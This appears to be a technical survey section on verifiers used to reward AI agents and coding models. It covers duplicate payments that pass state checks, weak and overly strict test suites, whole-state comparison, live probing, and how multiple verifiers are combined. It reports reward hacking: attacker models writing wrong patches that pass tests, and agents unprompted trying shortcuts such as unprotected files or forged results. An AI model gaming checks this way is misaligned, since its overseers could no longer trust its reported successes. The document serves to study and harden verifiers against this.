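Three published training methods would give the duplicate payment request the same full reward as the correct run, because both pass the same tests. CANOPY, the outcome-only method of Pu and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. Entropy-Preserving RL uses the share of tests that pass, and ProCredit adds a bonus for each gain in that share. Each paper reports training on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes the three dinner tasks.

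Sending a duplicate request earns no more reward than sending the correct set of requests, but training can still reinforce the duplicate. If the rollout containing it is the only one in its GRPO group that passes, the update makes everything in that rollout more likely, including the extra request.

Agents sometimes repeat payment requests without being prompted to. Among AppWorld's baseline runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those repeated the identical call. Six of the 29 left two identical new requests in the database. All 29 failed at least one test, so none passed undeservedly. They also came from other tasks, some of which have tests that count requests. An agent may repeat a write because it can't tell whether the first attempt worked, for instance after a timeout.

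Abrich trained no policy, so it is unknown whether training would make duplicates more common. The audit also does not estimate how often these verifiers give wrong verdicts. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and the only unrequested change tested in AppWorld was a repeat of the last call. The six duplicates count as only two findings, since variants of the same template almost always get the same verdict.

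A mutation study by Sun, published in August 2026, found a similar pattern. Abrich reports that Sun directly altered valid final states and ran the official verifiers of τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld on them. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox. Sun's AppWorld sample had no suitable collateral changes, so it couldn't have exposed the duplicates.

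### Wrong rejections, and checks that never see the state

State checks also sometimes fail an agent that has done the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers judged 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, to be wrong. In 16 of these cases the agent had done the task. In the other seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

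The reviewers examined only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures. OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a desktop computer, had wrongly rejected 8 of 57 because its checks didn't allow for alternative solutions. WebArena, which relies partly on matching text, had wrongly rejected 5 of 23. The reviewers found no wrong rejections among WorkArena's 24, but WorkArena also accepted all 36 of Abrich's runs with an extra field. A low rate of wrong rejections is therefore not evidence that a benchmark rarely accepts runs it should reject.

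A verifier that reads only the conversation is much less reliable than one that can inspect the state. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied the software that supplies a model with plans, runs its tools and checks its results. Six models handled simulated retail requests from τ²-bench. After each attempt, the same model read up to the last eight messages, without access to the database, and judged whether the task was complete. The researchers counted a *false pass* when the agent appeared to finish and the verifier didn't flag a problem, but the benchmark's hidden check found the result wrong.

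The verifier's rejections reduced false passes from 57.21% to 20.96% of the 229 attempts. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 right ones. In a small airline pilot, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong results and 7 of 17 right ones. These rates depend on the models tested, several of which were small, and on the benchmark's own check being correct.

The verifier in this study also acts too late to prevent harm. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, rejecting the run afterward does not reverse the refund.

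### Comparing the whole state

Abrich suggests replacing the separate assertions for each template with one comparison of the entire final state. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark on this principle, with 224 tasks in replicas of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The system copies the database tables before and after a run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task has assertions that specify the expected changes and how many of each there should be. Every change must match an assertion or affect only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. The score for a task is

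$$s=c\sum_{a}\text{sat}(a)$$

where sat(a) is 1 if assertion a holds and 0 otherwise. The factor c is 1 if the run made no unexplained changes and 0 if it made any. An agent that pays the supplier correctly but also deletes an old invoice scores 0, however many assertions hold. Since each assertion includes a count, a double payment fails too.

This strictness requires a lot of preparation. Developers must build a replica of every service and keep it faithful to the original. Pysklo and colleagues aimed to match the real services only for the requests that their tasks use. Language models drafted the tasks and assertions, and people checked that each task was possible. If a task has several acceptable results, the assertions must allow for all of them, or the verifier will reject correct work.

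Even a comparison of the whole state covers only what the replica records. Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications because the agent can't see them, but in the dinner task the second notification is part of why the duplicate is a nuisance. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* describes replicas as expensive and prone to drift from the real application. It proposes running the agent in the application itself and isolating the agent's changes at the database level.

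Abrich gives τ-bench as an example of a benchmark that compares the whole state, but Pysklo and colleagues write that it checks only the target state and would miss unrelated changes. Sun's results fit Abrich's description better, because none of the missed collateral changes came from τ²-bench.

### Probing the live environment

Writing a script to check each task is slow, and screenshots often don't show the evidence a verifier needs. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier operate the application after the agent has finished. One model, the Judge, reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't reach a verdict, a second model, the Probe, looks for the missing evidence in the live application and reports back.

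In one task, the agent had to disable a feature of a presentation program, but no screenshot showed the relevant setting. The trained Judge named the menu that contained it, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. When an untrained Judge named only the condition, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

On 414 OSWorld runs, the trained 4-billion-parameter Judge's verdicts matched those of the benchmark's scripted evaluators 74.09% of the time without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round. GPT-5.4, given a few examples but no training, reached 81.40%, though its probes used more than twice as many tokens.

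Probing adds model calls to each training rollout. It can also change the application, so the verifier gets only one attempt at each final state. Training the Judge still required scripted outcomes from OSWorld, and the skill transferred unevenly. Agreement was 77.50% on mobile tasks and 62.75% on web tasks, where training raised it by only 1.25 points.

Agreement with a script isn't the same as accuracy. Dong and colleagues found valid OSWorld solutions that the scripts rejected, so the Judge may be right in some cases where it disagrees with a script. The Judge and the script may also both miss an unrequested change. Language models seem to have trouble spotting such changes. In AgentHorizon, a test cited by Abrich, the judge that was best at detecting bad side effects caught them in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them.

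When Wang and colleagues used the trained verifier's verdicts as rewards, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more tasks out of 280. Rewards from the untrained verifier raised the share to 45.71%.

### What the final state leaves out

Different runs can end in the same state. An agent might pay the €600 before opening the amendment, or before getting an approval that company policy requires, and leave the same ledger as an agent that did everything in the right order. It might also change a customer's address by mistake and then change it back. Comparing the first and last states would show no difference, even if a parcel had gone to the wrong address in between.

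In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for problems of this kind in runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. An agent can, for example, tell a customer the wrong refund rule and still leave the database as required. GPT-5 judged whether three models had followed the customer-service policy, described it correctly and told customers the truth about their data and the agent's actions. It also judged how well they had served the customer. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation.

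The seriousness of such violations depends on which rule is broken. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score broke at least one procedural rule. But a common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which may do no harm. Evaluators who count violations therefore still need to judge which steps matter.

The final state also doesn't show why nothing changed. If an agent should refuse a request, the correct final state is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Abrich notes that τ-bench scores empty responses as successful on some tasks.

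Reading data leaves no trace in the records either. While looking for the supplier's contract, the agent could open the payroll file and still satisfy Δ = R. To detect this, a verifier needs a log of what the agent accessed. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) records the name, arguments and returned data of every tool call in 1,182 test cases. For each case, the evaluator has a list, hidden from the agent, of which sources the task covers and which are off limits.

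Benchmark records sometimes omit the final state. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou examined how far stored evidence supports published results. The evidence fully supported a 73.3% success rate for AppWorld. For AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the reported rate was 61.0%, but the evidence was compatible with any rate from 15.9% to 65.9%. Half of the outcomes were unknown, largely because the records didn't include the phone's state after the run.

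Other effects, such as an email to a stranger, occur outside the systems the verifier can inspect. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem by logging the data that each simulated business system receives. An evaluator can use these logs to detect that a tool call sent private information to the wrong place, even when the agent's final answer looks safe.

Detecting such a leak doesn't reverse it. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) examines agents that call tools speculatively, before they know whether they will need the results. The software can undo a change to its own records, but it can't take back what an outside provider has already received. The provider learns what the agent is working on even from an empty query to a collection of cancer records.

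## What test suites establish about code

A verifier can check an agent's code by running a *test suite*, which is a collection of tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares its behaviour with what the task requires. Passing the suite certifies only that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, in the environment where the tests ran.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that calculates a late-payment penalty. The penalty is 1.5% of the invoice if the payment is late, but never more than €1,000. The agent submits this:

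```python
def penalty(invoice, days_late):
    if days_late > 0:
        return 0.015 * invoice
    return 0
```

The suite has three tests.

| Invoice | Days late | Expected result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 12 | €600 | €600 |
| €40,000 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| €1,000 | 3 | €15 | €15 |

The program passes all three tests but does not apply the limit. For a late invoice of €100,000, it returns €1,500 instead of €1,000. A fourth test with a large invoice would expose the mistake, but a program that only stored the four expected answers would still pass.

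Test results depend on the environment, because the same code can pass on one machine and fail on another. Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*) leaves out 16 of that benchmark's 500 software repairs because they don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because a test needs network access. The environment can also help a wrong program pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that used to run its tests in the container where the agent had worked, so changes the agent made outside its submitted code could affect the grade. The new version applies the submitted code to a fresh copy and tests it there.

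### Training on weak tests

MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+ later generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the two suites to measure how weak tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the main criteria before collecting the data.

Zhang trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, using GRPO for 400 steps, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The versions differed only in whether a program earned its reward by passing the original tests or the extra tests. Zhang then tested both versions on 292 unseen exercises, always using extra tests, and repeated the procedure with two models from other families, which had about 1 and 1.3 billion parameters.

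The average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on the unseen exercises, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both models beat the untrained model by roughly two points. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming what the model learned. In all three families, the estimated harm was below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

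A false positive in this experiment is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives that earned a reward in the first family and found that 47.57% were wrong programs. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or failed the program for some other reason that wasn't a bug. Part of the 8.37-point gap therefore comes from correct programs that failed the larger suite, so even a hundred tests per exercise are an imperfect standard. The 47.57% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, and it was 68.84% before Zhang revised the rules for excusing a failure.

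A small audit before training predicted which exercises would produce the most false positives. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. The ranking of exercises by this share closely matched their ranking by false positives during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. In the other two families the correlation was 0.81 and 0.70. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

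#### Selection or learning

Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but three findings support the conclusion. The share of false positives was near its long-run level from the first training steps and did not grow. The untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. On the exercise with the largest persistent problem, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit.

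GRPO's formula helps explain this. If a right program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong one. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive that failed the extra tests. All the positive advantage in those groups went to these wrong programs, and a policy could in principle learn from that.

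When Zhang trained the two other models for longer, 800 steps with three seeds, the share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow. This is weak evidence for the smallest model, because the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time. The longer runs also used the same 250 exercises.

Larger models remain untested. A more capable policy might find ways to pass a weak suite that a small model never produces, and GRPO could then reinforce them. Exercises that need only one short function also offer fewer such ways to pass than tasks in which an agent edits a whole repository.

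### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a code repository and a description of a problem. The agent submits a *patch* (a set of changes to the code), and hidden tests check it. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that existing features still work. The tests come from the developers' original fix, known as the *reference patch*.

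*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch. An attacker language model wrote patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan counted a task as vulnerable only if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch on further inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) were vulnerable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

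These figures replace those in the audit's first version, from which Zhang cites a range of 25% to 28.5%. That version counted 14 vulnerable tasks, but in three of them the supposedly wrong patch was the real fix.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be correct, because a problem can have several valid solutions. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem description covers, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers had also seen part of the reference patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without that part, the stronger attacker's rate was 32.0%.

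Even a perfect vulnerability rate would only show what a determined attacker can achieve. To find out how often ordinary work passes undeservedly, researchers have to examine patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. Rajan examined such patches in data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, and in a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces. In *EviACT* (2026), which presents a program-repair agent, two reviewers judged a sample of the agent's passing patches by hand. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined patches that a 9B model wrote for tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to SWE-bench.

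| Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 873 from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data (Rajan) | 6.9% | A difference on an input in the description, then a model's review |
| 384 from Open-SWE-Traces (Rajan) | 2.3% | The same, with a stricter review |
| 100 from EviACT | 12%, with another 10% undecided | Two human reviewers |
| 1,854 from a 9B model before reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.1% | Two models' verdicts and a test run that exposed the error |

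The rates differ partly because the patches come from different agents and tasks. The standards differ too. Zhang and colleagues counted only patches that break something the original code did correctly, so their 26.1% leaves out incomplete fixes. (Whether a project's maintainers would merge a passing patch is a further question, which METR (2026) put to maintainers.)

#### Tasks at the command line

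Command-line tasks have similar weaknesses. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to pass 1,968 such tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't read the verifiers, yet they found shortcuts in 323 tasks, or 16%. Most relied on something the verifier accepted without checking, such as an unprotected file or a program's report about itself. A language model judged which passing attempts were shortcuts, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked its verdicts on 49 tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, for what appears to be the same audit.

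Agents also try shortcuts without being told to. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software on 20 large programming projects, each of which would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agent apparently tried to get around the task or its verifier. In 132 runs, the agent submitted work that contained a shortcut, and none of these submissions earned any reward.

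Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an adversarial agent look for ways to pass it without doing the work, and they fixed what it found. During the attempts, they restricted network access on some tasks and ran extra checks for forged results. These defences worked against every shortcut the audit identified. However, the audit could identify only shortcuts that left a trace in the logs or triggered a check, so any others that passed would have looked like honest successes.

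### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also be too strict. A project's developers write tests for their own solution, and those tests may require details that another correct solution doesn't share. An agent that sees only the problem description can't know about those details.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One suite imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task's tests cover three separate problems, only one of which is in the description.

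OpenAI selected tasks that its model struggled with, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken too. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers named most often was that the tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code can pass.

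Tests in training tasks also often reject patches that follow the task description. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in SWE-Gym by having coding agents write alternative patches that followed the description but differed from the reference in one suspicious detail. The tests rejected such a patch in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. In a sample of the original tasks, the tests did so for 74% of the tasks that the 9B model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too hard for a model may therefore just have an unfair test.

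When a policy sometimes meets an unstated requirement by chance, training reinforces the detail that met it. One SWE-Gym task requires a warning message but doesn't specify its wording, and a hidden test passes only if the message matches the original developers' sentence exactly. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only the wording test. GRPO gives only the two passing rollouts a positive advantage, so the update reinforces the wording. Under T1's assertion count, a failed assertion like this would reduce a correct program's reward by 0.05 instead of eliminating it.

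Removing such tasks seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained the 9B model on 512 original tasks, and separately on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Averaged over three seeds, the audited tasks raised its score from 60.2% to 62.6% on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks and from 53.5% to 56.2% on unseen SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks. Dropping only the tasks the model never solved gave no such gain.

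Adding tests to the audited set to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, much as in the MBPP experiment. False positives may still be harmful, because the new tests caught only a quarter of them. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores might not reflect a reduction in wrong patches.

### Hidden tests, generated tests and mutation

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code that works only for the inputs it has seen. An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for hidden ones. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks and found that only 51.52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own checks were correct.

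Hidden tests are fair only if the agent can work out what they require. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) bases its instructions and tests on the same existing source, such as the specification of a programming language. Many of its tasks also include public checks that let agents confirm they have understood the instructions, but the grade depends mostly on other cases. The verifier generally tests a program only through its external interface, so the program's internal structure doesn't affect the grade.

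Dan and colleagues tested fairness when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One engineer corrected a task's description, and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the corrected description alone. The correction went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and the whole project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

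Fair tests can still be too weak to catch wrong patches. Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and succeeded on 23. The engineers had discarded tasks when they noticed inadequate tests, but they had written almost no new tests.

In reinforcement learning, each reward also gives the policy a little information about the hidden tests. In the task with the warning message, for example, training could teach the policy a sentence it was never shown.

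#### Generating more tests

A language model can easily write many additional tests, but those tests also need to be checked. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, then ran them on the reference patches, which are known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. The causes included wrong import paths and assertions that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

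Discarding every test that fails on the reference patch removes these defects, but the remaining tests may not reject any wrong patches. In Rajan's runs with this filter, a language model judged which tests would reject the wrong patch. 42 of its positive verdicts could be checked by running the tests, and in 16 of these cases the wrong patch still passed.

A test can accept the reference patch and still reject other correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports this problem in SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens the test suites in SWE-bench Verified. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the first set of new tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch. After the researchers revised or removed those tests, the stronger suites rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

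Zhong and colleagues use a third model to keep the verifier from becoming too strict. One model looks for a shortcut, another changes the verifier to block it, and the third tries to solve the task without a shortcut. The change stays only if the third model's solution passes. On 77 command-line tasks, this process reduced a stronger attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%. For a benchmark of GPU code, the researchers saved time by checking each change against a single reference solution. One change passed this check but blocked a standard way of compiling code that the reference solution didn't use.

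#### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing, which Abrich adapted for agent benchmarks, measures how many faulty versions of a correct program, called mutants, a suite catches. In a correct version of the penalty function, the first return line would cap the amount at €1,000. A mutant without the cap passes all three tests, so none of them checks the cap. A mutant that also charges for payments made on time fails the test with zero days late.

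*Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) applies a simple form of this method to a collection of real software faults. The researchers delete one statement at a time from a faulty program and check whether the program then passes its test suite. Such a deletion is rarely a proper repair, so a pass usually points to a weak suite.

Planting errors also works for testing verifiers that check data instead of code. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. An agent instructed to find shortcuts had already tried four of those five tasks without finding any, so planted errors can reveal weaknesses that an attacker misses.

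A test suite can detect every mutant and still reject correct solutions. A test that accepted only the exact text of the reference program, for example, would reject every mutant and every other correct solution. Finding this fault requires correct programs from people or models that haven't seen the reference, such as the solutions that Dan and colleagues' second engineers wrote.

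## Combining several verifiers and using their disagreement

Test suites, ledger checks and citation checks catch different kinds of bad work, so developers often use several verifiers for one task. They then need a rule for combining the verdicts into one training reward. In the table, vₖ is the verdict of verifier k (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) and wₖ is a weight.

| Rule | Reward | How it typically fails |
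|---|---|---|
| All checks required | v₁ × v₂ × … | A rejection by any one check removes the whole reward |
| Weighted sum | w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … | The policy pursues the easiest term alone |
| Gate | v₁ × (1 + w₂v₂ + …) | The other checks teach nothing while v₁ is 0 |
| Vote | 1 if more than half accept | The verifiers share a blind spot |
| Cost limit | r − λc, where c is a cost and λ its price | The average stays within the limit but single rollouts go far beyond it |

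Requiring a rollout to pass every check lets through the least bad work but also discards the most training signal. If each of the four checks on the contract task independently rejects 5% of good work, only 81% of good rollouts pass all four. Partly finished work also earns no reward. A policy that passes each check half the time, independently, passes all four in one rollout out of 16, so 77% of groups of four rollouts contain no success.

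### Adding rewards together in GRPO

A weighted sum keeps the partial credit, but GRPO then normalizes the total, which discards information about where the credit came from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO* with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail checks. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though the better rollout passes both checks in the second case.

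GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of reward k in the group. A further normalization over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. In the example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −2 and +2 before the batch normalization.

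The two methods also differ when rollouts reach the same total in different ways. Suppose that, of four rollouts on the contract task, only the first makes the right payment and only the second and third cite the right clause. Ordinary GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. With separate normalization and equal weights, the first gets 0.73 and the next two get 0.42, because fewer rollouts got the payment right than the clause. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that summing rewards before normalizing makes all rollouts with equal totals indistinguishable, and that normalizing each reward first usually keeps them distinct.

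GDPO doesn't always help. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe a group of three rollouts in which one check accepts the first two and the other accepts only the third. They expect GDPO to produce a training signal here, but the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

Summing rewards also causes problems when their scales differ. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward with the largest range dominates the total. If two rewards trade off against each other, the totals may also be almost equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. For example, two rollouts with totals of 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1. Normalizing each reward separately removes both problems but can create a similar one, since a score that varies only between 0.50 and 0.51 within a group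 gets as much influence as a check that some rollouts pass and others fail.

In practice, GDPO's gains over GRPO are moderate. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.33% to 80.66%. For a 3B model, accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87%. When they kept GRPO and only removed its division by the standard deviation, the 1.5B model never learned the format. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train an agent that answers questions by searching.

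### The easy term, and putting it behind a gate

A policy can still learn the easiest reward first when rewards are normalized separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded math answers for being correct and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5B model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

In tests of a 7B model on AIME, a mathematics competition, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit. The number clearly rose only at 0.25. The researchers got better results with a gate that gave the length reward only when the answer was also right, so a short wrong answer received no reward.

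| Training | Right answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length rewarded for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length rewarded for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only for right answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only for right answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than before training. Adding the gate raised accuracy but made outputs somewhat longer, and only GDPO with the gate made the model both more accurate and more concise than it was before training.

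Rewarding a property that seems to be part of correctness can make programs less correct. In an experiment on programming problems, the same researchers rewarded passing tests and brevity, then added a third reward for code that runs without crashing, even if it returns the wrong result. With GDPO, the share of crashing programs on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed stayed about the same there (65.8% before, 65.6% after) but fell from 48.4% to 45.1% on another benchmark, TACO.

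When a gate fails an output, the checks behind it add nothing to the reward, so the policy can't learn from them. For this reason, LongRLVR still awards a tenth of the evidence score when the answer is wrong. A gate also lets an error in one verifier remove the whole reward. In Agent-Diff, leaving one harmless field off the ignore list would reduce the reward for otherwise perfect work to zero.

### Limits on costs

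Some requirements limit an amount, such as the number of tool calls. A developer can turn the limit into a pass-or-fail check, as in the length reward, or can apply a penalty λ to each unit and raise λ while the average amount exceeds the limit. The penalty adjusts automatically, but it controls only the average.

An average can hide extreme cases. In the length experiment with the 1.5B model, GRPO kept an almost perfect length score throughout, but after about 400 steps the longest response in each batch began to grow sharply. This only wastes tokens, but a similar failure would matter more with payments. An agent that pays twice in one rollout out of 100, and once in each of the others, averages 1.01 payments, which a limit on the average might allow. Irreversible harms therefore need a check on each rollout.

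### What a second check adds

Developers also combine verifiers that test the same property, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. This helps less when the verifiers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two checks each accept 95% of good results and 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.95² = 90.25% of good results and 0.1² = 1% of bad ones. If their false acceptances have a correlation of ρ, the share of bad results that both accept is

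$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where p is each check's rate of false acceptance. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The table assumes that wrong rejections stay independent, and the gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates in percentage points.

| Rule | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted, independent | Gap | Bad results accepted, correlation 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
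| One check | 95% | 10% | 85 | 10% | 85 |
| Both must accept | 90.25% | 1% | 89.25 | 5.5% | 84.75 |
| Either may accept | 99.75% | 19% | 80.75 | 14.5% | 85.25 |

With independent errors, requiring both checks widens the gap by more than four points. With correlated false acceptances, the gap is slightly smaller than for one check alone. The gap matters because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, it scales the strength of the training signal when errors depend only on whether a result is good. (If the wrong rejections also have a correlation of 0.5, both checks accept 92.6% of good results and the gap is 87.1 points, a small improvement on one check.)

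On a hard task where only 20% of results are good, about 30% of what a single check accepts is bad. Requiring both checks lowers that share to 4% if their errors are independent and to 20% with the correlation. The second check therefore still removes bad results from the rewarded set, but far fewer than it would if the errors were independent.

The arithmetic applies to checks that test the same property. The four checks on the contract task test different properties, so a developer who drops the payment check because the amount check is reliable would leave the payment untested, even with a second check on the amount.

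### Nine judges, about two votes

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the majority's. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and was at most 0.60.

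A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges already give about 1.96, and no number of judges with this average correlation could exceed about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, with the same individual error rates on items of similar difficulty, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. On two other sets of the same kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

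Pairs with no clear answer could explain some of this correlation, but on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 votes. The result was similar, at 1.99 votes, in a test where judges chose the better of two responses.

Obvious remedies didn't work. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation. Weighting them by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Dropping one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

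Kohli tested judges on classification and on choosing between two responses, so the correlation between judges may be higher or lower on long agent rollouts. Gupta and Joshi mention another method, CARE, which models the judges' shared influences and beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study tested its aggregation methods as a training reward.

### Finding verifier bugs before training

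Disagreement between verifiers is useful even when neither is fully trustworthy, because it points to a case worth inspecting. Inspection takes the least effort before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs.

Ray wrote a loose and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of output: arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls, and short Python programs. A generator then produced faulty outputs of known types, and both verifiers graded each one. An output that the loose verifier accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

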